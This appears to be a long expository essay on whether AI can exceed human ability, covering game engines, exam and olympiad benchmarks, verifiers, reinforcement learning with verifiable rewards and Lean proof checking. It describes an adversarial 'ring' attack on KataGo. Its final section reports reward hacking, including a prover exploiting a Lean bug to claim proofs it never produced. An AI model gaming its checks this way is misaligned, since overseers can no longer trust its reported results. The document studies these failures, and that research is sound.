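AlphaZero scored about 57% against Stockfish in their main 2018 match, a lead of only about 50 rating points. The many draws keep the gap small, and they may or may not mean that chess engines are near perfect play. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so the comparison with humans does not depend on this match.

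Examining positions quickly clearly helped Deep Blue, but AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Much of its strength came from selecting the moves most worth examining, though it still examined far more positions than a human grandmaster can.

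Chess engines have continued to improve. The highest official rating any human has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014, while the best engines are rated around 3,600 or higher on engine rating lists. A gap of about 700 to 750 points would give the human an expected score of less than 2%, mostly from draws. This estimate is rough because engines earn these ratings by playing one another. Matches on equal terms no longer attract much interest. The last major one was in 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost to the program Deep Fritz.

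### The argument from chess

The best human chess players are not at the limit of what is possible in chess, and machines kept improving after reaching human level. These results support the conclusion that human level is not a general barrier for AI.

The first premise is secure, because programs have beaten the human champions, and later programs have beaten those programs. The way the programs improved supports the second premise. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee on its second day of training, and the larger version finished more than 1,400 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Its progress did not stall near the strength of the best humans, as it should have if human level were a barrier. There was no reason to expect a stall, because the training procedure does not refer to people and adjusts the network in the same way whether the program plays like a beginner or better than a champion.

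Chess, shogi and Go programs disprove a "general barrier" if the term means, as some people hold, that no machine can surpass humans at anything or that nothing can outdo its maker. But machines might still not surpass people at medicine or at writing novels, because those tasks might have ceilings that chess does not.

If a proposed reason for a ceiling on AI would also have applied to chess, the chess results show that it is a bad reason. For example, people built the chess programs, and the programs still passed every human player. Someone can accept those results and still doubt that AI will write superhuman novels, on the grounds that nobody can say for certain which of two novels is better. That reason would not have applied to chess, because the rules determine who won.

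Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that researchers have compared chess to the fruit fly since the 1960s, as a simple subject whose study can teach scientists about more complicated ones. Biologists can generalise from fruit flies because flies share much of their biology with other animals. To generalise from chess to another task in the same way, researchers have to say what the two have in common.

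AlphaZero's success at three games shows that its method works beyond Go, but the networks it trains are less general. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), that systems with very high skill at a specific task often failed when the task changed slightly.

### What games make easy

The main objection to generalising from these results is that board games are unusually well suited to machines that learn from experience. Samuel chose checkers partly because it has a definite goal and known rules, and he observed that many economically important problems do not have such rules.

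Exact rules let the search work out without error what each move leads to. They also let a computer simulate whole games without a real board. If each of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games had been an experiment that took a day, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would have needed more than 13 years to complete them. Every game also ends with an undisputed result, and self-play ensures that the program always has an opponent of its own strength.

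Not all of these conditions are essential. MuZero, a later DeepMind program that Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2020, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi without using the rules to look ahead. Instead, it learned to predict what it needed to know about the effects of its moves. But it still had to play a very large number of games, and the rules still decided who won them.

In 1960, Wiener described what could go wrong without a faithful simulator, using the example of a learning machine that would direct a nuclear war. The machine would have to practise on a war game, because humanity might not survive enough real wars for it to learn from. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the country's survival. Self-play could make such a machine superhuman at the war game without making it any better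 at protecting the country.

These objections limit how far one can generalise from chess, but they don't weaken the evidence that machines can surpass people. They are a reason to look for other tasks where attempts take few resources and a computer can score them accurately.

### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

Another objection is that the Go programs are less reliable than their ratings suggest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learned through self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings.

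The attacker won by leading KataGo into a particular kind of mistake, not by being a generally stronger player. In the most effective version, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a large number of stones at once. The trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to beat top programs consistently without help from a computer.

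Self-play may miss this sort of weakness because both sides share it. If neither copy of the network detects that a ring of stones is in danger, neither will attack it, and the network will never learn that it needs defending. Averaging across teachers is limited in the same way when they share mistakes.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences against this attack: training on positions that people had constructed to illustrate it, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

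KataGo therefore plays superhuman Go against people who play in the usual way, but not against an opponent who knows its weakness. A system's high average can hide positions that it plays worse than an amateur would. This matters most when someone has a reason to search for those positions.

The attacks do not support the idea of a barrier at human level. KataGo's best play is still far better than any person's, and its blunders are mistakes that human players know how to avoid. If human ability were the limit, we would expect the programs to fail on the positions that are hardest for people, but they sometimes fail on positions that people find easy. AlphaGo Zero had a milder version of this problem during training, when it was slow to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

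### Whether people can learn what the machines found

The self-taught programs rediscovered much of what people knew about their games and then departed from it. AlphaGo Zero found common corner sequences that professionals play, but it eventually favoured variations that nobody had known. AlphaZero found the most popular human chess openings by itself. In shogi, it sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, which goes against shogi theory, according to the champion Yoshiharu Habu in DeepMind's announcement.

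If people could learn these ideas, the best human players might close part of the gap. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025). They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that accompanied its choice of one plan over another, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it helped another network choose better moves in new positions and appeared characteristic of AlphaZero's games but not of human games.

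Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to such puzzles, and tried new ones on the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first. Nobody had explained the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from the moves.

The experiment had only four players, so it can't show how much other people would benefit or how much their results in real games would improve. It does suggest that AlphaZero's advantage comes partly from ideas that people can understand but had not found. This counts against one version of the abstraction barrier, because AlphaZero had no human concepts to recombine. But AlphaZero is not a language model, so its success does not show that a system trained on human text would form new concepts as readily.

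## What standardised test scores can and cannot show

Examinations share some of the features that make board games easy for machines to learn. The questions have agreed answers, marking is quick, and thousands of people have taken the same paper. Examinations also cover subjects such as law and biology, so they seem to offer evidence about work that has little in common with chess. The argument from tests is that language models' scores rose through the human percentiles on one examination after another without slowing at the human average. As with the Go programs, this counts against a barrier at human level.

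### The bar examination

The best-known case is the Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did much better than guessing on the multiple-choice part but did not pass it. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the whole examination, around the 90th percentile, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5, around the 10th.

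A percentile depends on who else sat the test. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2023) found that GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking on the bar exam was based on February sittings in Illinois. Many February test-takers failed the previous July, and they tend to score lower than first-time takers. Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among other groups of test-takers.

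| Comparison group | Whole examination | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | |
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The researchers who first reported its result rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but the choice of comparison group clearly matters. Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that people who passed are the right group for comparing GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Against that group, it was about average overall and weak at essays. The improvement over GPT-3.5 is large whichever group one chooses, and the argument from tests depends only on that improvement.

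A test-taker can also have a high percentile despite a low mark. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on that year's JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. GPT-4 earned about 21% of the available marks on the questions without images, but this would have placed it between the 80th and 90th percentiles because most applicants find the exam extremely hard.

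Percentiles also distort the speed of progress. If scores follow a bell curve, a system must improve by about 2.6 standard deviations to go from the 10th percentile to the 90th, but improving by about one more takes it only to the 99th. A graph of percentiles will therefore flatten near the top even if the system improves at a constant rate, so the flattening is not evidence of a barrier.

### Olympiads

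Competitions for gifted students are much harder than professional examinations, and their organisers write new problems every year. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems, worth 42 points in total. It requires full proofs, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, so guessing the final answer correctly earns few points. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three.

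| Contest | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | Google: 4 of 6 problems | Silver-medal standard |
| IMO 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI: 35/42 each | Gold-medal standard; five contestants scored 42 |
| IMO 2026 | RedNote and Huawei: 42/42 each | Seven of 666 contestants scored 42 |
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI: 49th percentile | Just below a bronze medal |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI: 98th percentile | Five of 330 contestants scored higher |
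| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems; Google DeepMind: 10 | No team solved all 12 |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA: 535.4/600 | The best contestant scored 498.27 |

The systems also became faster. Google's 2024 system spent two to three days on the IMO problems (SpaceDaily, 2025), while its 2025 system kept to the official limit of 4.5 hours a session. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that in 2026 the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit their solutions within a time limit, and sent them to the IMO's organisers for grading. It also reports that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other leading models and that each scored 42.

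OpenAI's results at the IOI are the clearest evidence against a barrier at the human average. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system was almost exactly at the middle of the field in 2024 and ahead of nearly everyone a year later.

NVIDIA's system then outscored the best contestant. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report that they ran it during the 2026 contest, before the problems became public, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

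Unlike a student, the system writes many candidate programs for each problem. It submits a varied selection and uses the scores to write better ones. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version averaged 304 points with a single attempt and 502 after five rounds of ten submissions, against a gold-medal threshold of 438. The result therefore reflects both the model and this search, and the people the system beat were school students working alone.

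### When everyone gets full marks

A test is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. For example, GPT-4 got the top mark of 5 in Advanced Placement (AP) Biology, an American school examination, but OpenAI could place it only at the 85th percentile because 15% of students also got a 5. A system that knew far more biology than any of those students would have received the same mark.

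Models now also score near the maximum on some much harder tests. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, scored 38% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%.

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the tests, released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.26%. The ARC Prize leaderboard lists GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

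At least one prominent expert-level test still had room for higher scores in August 2026. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult academic questions with short, known answers, and the best score Artificial Analysis measured on it that month was 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5.

Saturation can hide large differences between models. GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, but on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 scored 99.95% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%.

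A capped score can also hide how far a player exceeds a human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how few actions they need compared with that baseline, and under the original rules no level could count for more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced changes to the scoring, explains that a person could therefore beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still finish below 100%. GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed the level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A score of nearly 100% does not show that margin, so researchers could find it only by counting the actions.

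Scores near the maximum are also sensitive to details of the test. The notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* record faults in two problems, including an error in the grading program. The set had 48 problems, each worth about two percentage points, so one faulty problem could reverse the order of two leading models.

The way researchers run a model can affect its score even more. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

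### Questions the model may have seen

A model's training data may contain the test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can really solve a share s of the questions, but a share f has leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score is then

f + (1 − f) × s.

If a model can solve 60% of a test's questions and a quarter of the questions have leaked into its training data, it scores 70%. Outsiders usually can't correct for this because they don't know what share of the questions leaked. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that OpenAI, citing competition, published no details of GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company could confirm that the data didn't include the bar examination questions.

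Test-makers can look for signs of a leak by keeping some questions or solutions secret and comparing a model's scores on the secret and shared material. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has all 290 problems in the three easier tiers, but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4 it has 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the easier tiers GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions were withheld. A leak would produce a gap in that direction. But in Tier 4 the model solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the others, and neither gap was statistically significant.

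Even when a test question is secret, published work may make it easier to answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that every earlier model had failed, apparently because it found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The mathematician who wrote the problem didn't know the paper existed. Finding the paper was useful research, but not the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

New problems are the best protection against contamination, which makes the olympiad results more convincing than the bar examination results. Contamination can't explain a high score on unpublished problems, though a new problem may still resemble an old one. In First Proof, an even stricter test, four AI systems attempted ten research-level problems that were not in their training data, and specialists graded the answers. Nature reported in 2026 that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. Since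 then, OpenAI has announced that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems, the kind of work that such tests were meant to anticipate.

### Passing the examination and doing the job

An exam gives candidates the relevant facts and the questions to answer, whereas a tax accountant may have to find the facts in a client's files and notice a problem the client never mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests AI agents on 50 professional tax assignments of this sort, which together include 1,789 files. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%, although it scored nearly full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4.

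The pass mark is strict because an attempt must satisfy 95% of the grading criteria. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in tests that models fail. A low pass rate doesn't prove that the models are worse than accountants, because that comparison would require accountants to attempt the same assignments under the same rule. The low pass rate does show that excellent results in mathematics don't guarantee reliable work on a client's taxes.

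A high test score doesn't guarantee success at long tasks, partly because errors accumulate. In an examination, each mistake loses one mark, so a candidate who answers 95% of the questions correctly has done very well. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a mistake in any step spoils the result, and mistakes are independent. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the job correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). People reduce this risk by checking their work, but a model can't correct mistakes it doesn't detect.

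Examinations were also designed for people. A person who passes the bar examination has usually spent years studying law and can be expected to manage ordinary tasks it doesn't test, such as asking a client for a missing document. A language model may have learned the examination's contents without those skills. GPT-4's uneven gains over GPT-3.5 support this suspicion. According to the journal version of Martínez's paper, GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points on the bar examination, 40 on the law school admission test and none on a standard test of writing.

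### Contests in which the score can keep rising

Examiners normally set questions whose answers somebody already knows. Full marks can therefore show, at most, that a system has matched the combined knowledge of the people who wrote the test, which may be more than any one of them has. Evidence of ability above the human range has to come from tasks without such an answer key. These include problems that no human had solved and optimisation contests, in which a computer scores every solution and a better one always earns more points, up to the best possible one.

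AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, holds a yearly final for some of the world's best competitors. In the "heuristic" division, they write programs for a single open-ended problem, such as planning production in a factory. OpenAI's model came second in 2025 after leading for most of the ten-hour contest. Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, won with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5% according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

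In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people, at a cost of about $1,300. It found a method the problem's author had not anticipated. But its rating over many contests was equivalent to 66th place among active competitors, so the win did not show that it was reliably better than the best humans.

The 2026 final was much more one-sided. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won easily, even though the organisers chose a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people and gave everyone two days. The system then won the algorithm division, which has problems with exact solutions, by 8,300 points to 4,300. It solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

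These finals are stronger evidence than the olympiads because the opponents were among the best adult competitors in the world. Together with the IOI result, they show that AI systems have passed through the whole range of human performance in timed programming contests. The mathematics olympiad supports a weaker conclusion because a system with 42 points has only tied with the best students.

It is much harder to say how far the programming systems are beyond the best humans. OpenAI's system solved every problem in the algorithm final, so its score shows only a minimum level of ability. Heuristic scores can keep rising, but each problem has its own scoring formula, so 10% more points may be a small improvement on one problem and a huge one on another. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the winning heuristic entry of 2026, but stressed that this was hard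 to predict. A better estimate would require many contests between AI systems of different strengths, including some weak enough to lose to people. Games of this kind link the ratings of chess engines to those of human players.

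## What makes a domain checkable, and why that matters

A computer can score an entry in a programming contest without being able to write one. Similarly, the rules of chess were enough to determine who had won AlphaZero's games. Researchers call a procedure that scores attempts a verifier. A system can learn from its own attempts wherever a verifier can identify good work, even if nobody can show the system how to produce it.

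### Producing and checking

A Sudoku player may try many numbers before finding the right ones, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeats in each row, column and box. The gap between finding and checking is much wider for factoring. Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that a computer can check two proposed 1,000-digit factors in a split second, although finding them is practically impossible. A mathematician may search for a proof for years, while a reader only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before it.

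Computer scientists study a precise version of the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most experts think they differ. If they do, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no fast general method for finding them. Training an AI system doesn't depend on the answer, because P versus NP concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows without limit. Training only requires checking to be usefully easier than solving on the problems people want solved.

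Checking an answer can also take as much work as producing it, or more. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

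People can widen the gap in difficulty between solving a problem and checking an answer by preparing in advance. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for a program. The person who writes the key need not be able to solve the problem, because they can start from the answer. For example, they can multiply two primes to make a factoring question.

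### The parts of checkability

A verifier can pass a wrong attempt or reject a right one. Its speed and cost limit how many attempts a system can learn from. If its score also distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt, the system can improve before it has fully succeeded at anything.

| What the verifier judges | False passes | False rejections | Speed and cost | Credit for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
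| A finished chess game | None | None | Instant, almost free | Little: win, draw or loss |
| A proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs | Almost none, if the statement is right | Sound arguments that leave out details | Usually seconds or minutes, cheap | None for an unfinished proof |
| A program, by unit tests | Bugs that no test covers | Programs that differ from the tests in some harmless way | Usually seconds, cheap | Some: the share of tests passed |
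| A drug, by clinical trial | A few per cent of useless drugs | Often 10–20% of useful drugs | Years, millions of dollars | Yes: the size of the effect |
| An essay, by a reader | Common | Common | Minutes or hours of a person's time | Yes, but readers disagree |

The chess verifier is perfectly reliable only about who won. A player can blunder and still win, so the result of one game is weak evidence about any single move. AlphaZero could learn from such results because it played millions of games.

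Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the output with what it should be. They don't check inputs that nobody thought to include. A drug trial is more careful than most unit tests, but it is so slow that it is much harder to use for training. If each trial takes three years, ten rounds of feedback take 30 years, even when researchers test thousands of drugs at once. When readers disagree about what makes an essay good, nobody can be certain which judgments are wrong.

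A domain is checkable if a verifier is accurate, fast and cheap enough for the number of attempts that training requires. Checkability is a matter of degree. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) places mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests on the checkable side, and creative writing and open-ended questions on the other.

### How a verifier trains a model

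Training with verifiable rewards is a feedback loop. The model attempts each task many times, a program computes the rewards by checking the answers, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. As the model improves, developers can give it harder tasks that it can now sometimes solve.

In the simplest version, developers throw away the model's failed attempts and train it to imitate those that passed. This is still imitation learning, but the examples are better than the model's average attempt.

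The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how little human demonstration this requires. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model without any human-written reasoning to copy at this stage. It rewarded the model using simple rules, which involved checking its answers, running its code and checking its format. Because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek first trained the final model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation of selected attempts (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that training with verifiable rewards had become a standard major stage that year.

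A common way to update the model is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same question. Each attempt i receives a reward r_i, and its "advantage" A_i measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the words in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one, with a limit on how far a single update can go.

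Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward m is then 0.25, and the standard deviation s is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. Training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts had been right, its advantage would have been about 2.6.

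The formula compares each attempt with the model's own average, so nobody has to tell the model how well it should have done. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, they have the same reward and the model can't learn anything from the question. The method in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore drops any group without at least one right and one wrong answer.

A single verdict applies to every step of an attempt, just as the result of a chess game applies to every move, so training also reinforces mistaken steps when the answer happens to be right. These errors in reinforcement tend to cancel out only over many attempts, which is one reason the speed and cost of checking matter so much.

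### How many attempts, and how accurate a verifier

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts have about a 15% chance of including a success, and 256 attempts have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). A model that nearly always fails at a problem can therefore still produce a right answer for training to reinforce. But if the chance per attempt is one in a million, 256 attempts have only about a 0.03% chance of including a success.

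The 1% must be the success rate on that problem. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others also averages 1%, but it would solve no more problems with 256 attempts at each.

Finding a right answer is useful only if the verifier can distinguish it from the wrong ones. Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are right, it passes those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers, so only about half of the answers it accepts are right.

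| Model's success rate | Share of accepted answers that are right, if 1% of wrong answers pass | The same, if 0.01% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

A verifier that works well on easy problems may be useless on hard ones. This matters for whether AI can surpass people, because to do so it has to learn from problems it rarely solves.

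False rejections usually do less damage. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones at random, the model needs about twice as many attempts, but every answer it learns from is still correct. False rejections are more harmful when they fall on a particular kind of correct answer. If the verifier rejected every proof that used an unfamiliar method, for example, training would steer the model away from such methods, which is another case of the grader ceiling.

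### The "verifier's law"

Wei proposed a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI to do something "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". His criteria for verifiability resemble the parts above. People should agree on what a good solution is. Checking should take seconds, work on many solutions at once and closely track their quality, and the score should rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all of these criteria. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones, the kind of problem Google applied AlphaEvolve to.

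Wei's claim is a good rule of thumb, but not a law. "Proportional" implies a measurement that nobody has made. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to check. But he notes that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular. AI has therefore had few well-known chances to fail at them, and we can't tell from this record how much of its success was due to the tasks being easy to check.

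Training needs a way to tell better attempts from worse ones, which even a perfect verifier may not provide. A verifier for factoring is objective, instant and never wrong, but a pair of primes whose product is off by one digit may be nowhere near the right pair. Wei says averaging results over many examples can make up for pass-or-fail scoring, but this works only when some attempts pass, and none do with 2,000-digit products.

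*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with earlier software. Traditional programs automate what people can specify as exact rules, while neural networks automate what people can verify. This requires that a system can restart a task, attempt it many times and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. The need to restart is not on Wei's list, and it excludes a good deal of important work. A diplomat, for example, can't rerun a failed negotiation to see what a different offer would have achieved.

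Karpathy expected AI to improve rapidly at verifiable tasks, possibly passing the best experts, and the 2026 AtCoder finals fit that prediction. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, reports that he argued in April 2026 that a model's abilities also depend on what the laboratories choose to train it on, and that he gave the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an example. AI may therefore still do a checkable task badly because nobody has built the training for it. Karpathy also thinks that everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order. If he is right, being hard to check delays progress on a task but does not put a ceiling on it.

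### How Lean checks a proof

Outside games, Lean comes closest to an ideal verifier. It is a programming language, and LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that a theorem in Lean is a function's declared type. The theorem's assumptions are the function's inputs, and its conclusion is the type of the output. A proof is a program that turns the inputs into an output of that type. Lean checks a proof the way other languages check for type errors, such as a function that returns a word when it was declared to return a number.

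Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by the language's creator, uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The proof receives the k for n and has to supply one for n². It supplies 2k² + 2k, and Lean confirms that

n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

If someone tried to prove that 3 is odd by supplying k = 2, Lean would reject the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

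People usually write Lean proofs with commands called tactics, which fill in many small steps automatically. Tactics can be complicated and may contain bugs, and an AI system that chooses them may be guessing, but this does not matter much because the result must be a complete proof that Lean's kernel accepts. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. A mathematician who trusts the kernel does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

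Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The claim that a − b + b always equals a looks true, but it is false for these numbers. When a = 2 and b = 3, the left side equals 3.

Such errors are common even in the collections that researchers use to test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five well-known benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software could certify the fault, for instance by finding numbers that made the supposed theorem false. These figures are not error rates, because the versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms.

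One combinatorics problem had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any combinatorics. Another problem's formal version required a proof of an inequality but omitted the harder-to-formalise task of determining when the two sides are equal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such faults can raise or lower a prover's score. De Moura accepts that people must still read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what was meant.

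Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, even though the result is uninteresting.

The kernel itself can contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the famous Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

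*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends checking untrusted proofs with several kernels written by different people, since a false proof would then need to exploit a bug in each of them. This is a much stronger test, but it isn't perfect. The Reference's release note for the repair, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), says that one independent kernel did not share the bug but had a different one, and that a single false proof could exploit both.

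### Reward hacking

A system hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what the verifier was supposed to measure. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of the proof assistant Lean that let a search command report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes, warns that proof assistants must have no backdoors because reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors".

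Models learn to exploit such flaws during training without anyone looking for them. If one attempt in a hundred passes because it is right and another passes because of a bug in the checker, both get the same reward and both become more likely. Exploiting the bug is often easier to do reliably than solving the problem, and the same exploit may work on every problem. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

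*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) measured the effect on 60 small programming tasks. A program's true score was the share of eight inputs for which it gave the right output. One verifier ran each program to find this score, while the other had learned to estimate it from superficial features, such as how often each instruction appeared. Each verifier picked the program it scored highest from a growing number of candidates.

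With one candidate, the average true score was 0.08. With 2,048 candidates, the verifier that ran the programs picked ones that averaged 0.83. The learned verifier's estimates also kept rising, but the true score of the candidates it picked peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 by 2,048. In a larger family of programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling.

Random errors alone would not produce such a fall. Reddy M and Karmakar show that if a verifier's scores and the true quality follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, choosing the highest-scored attempt gives ρ times the gain from a perfect verifier. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is half as large but always grows with more attempts. A decline requires errors that particular attempts can exploit, and a wider search is more likely to find those attempts.

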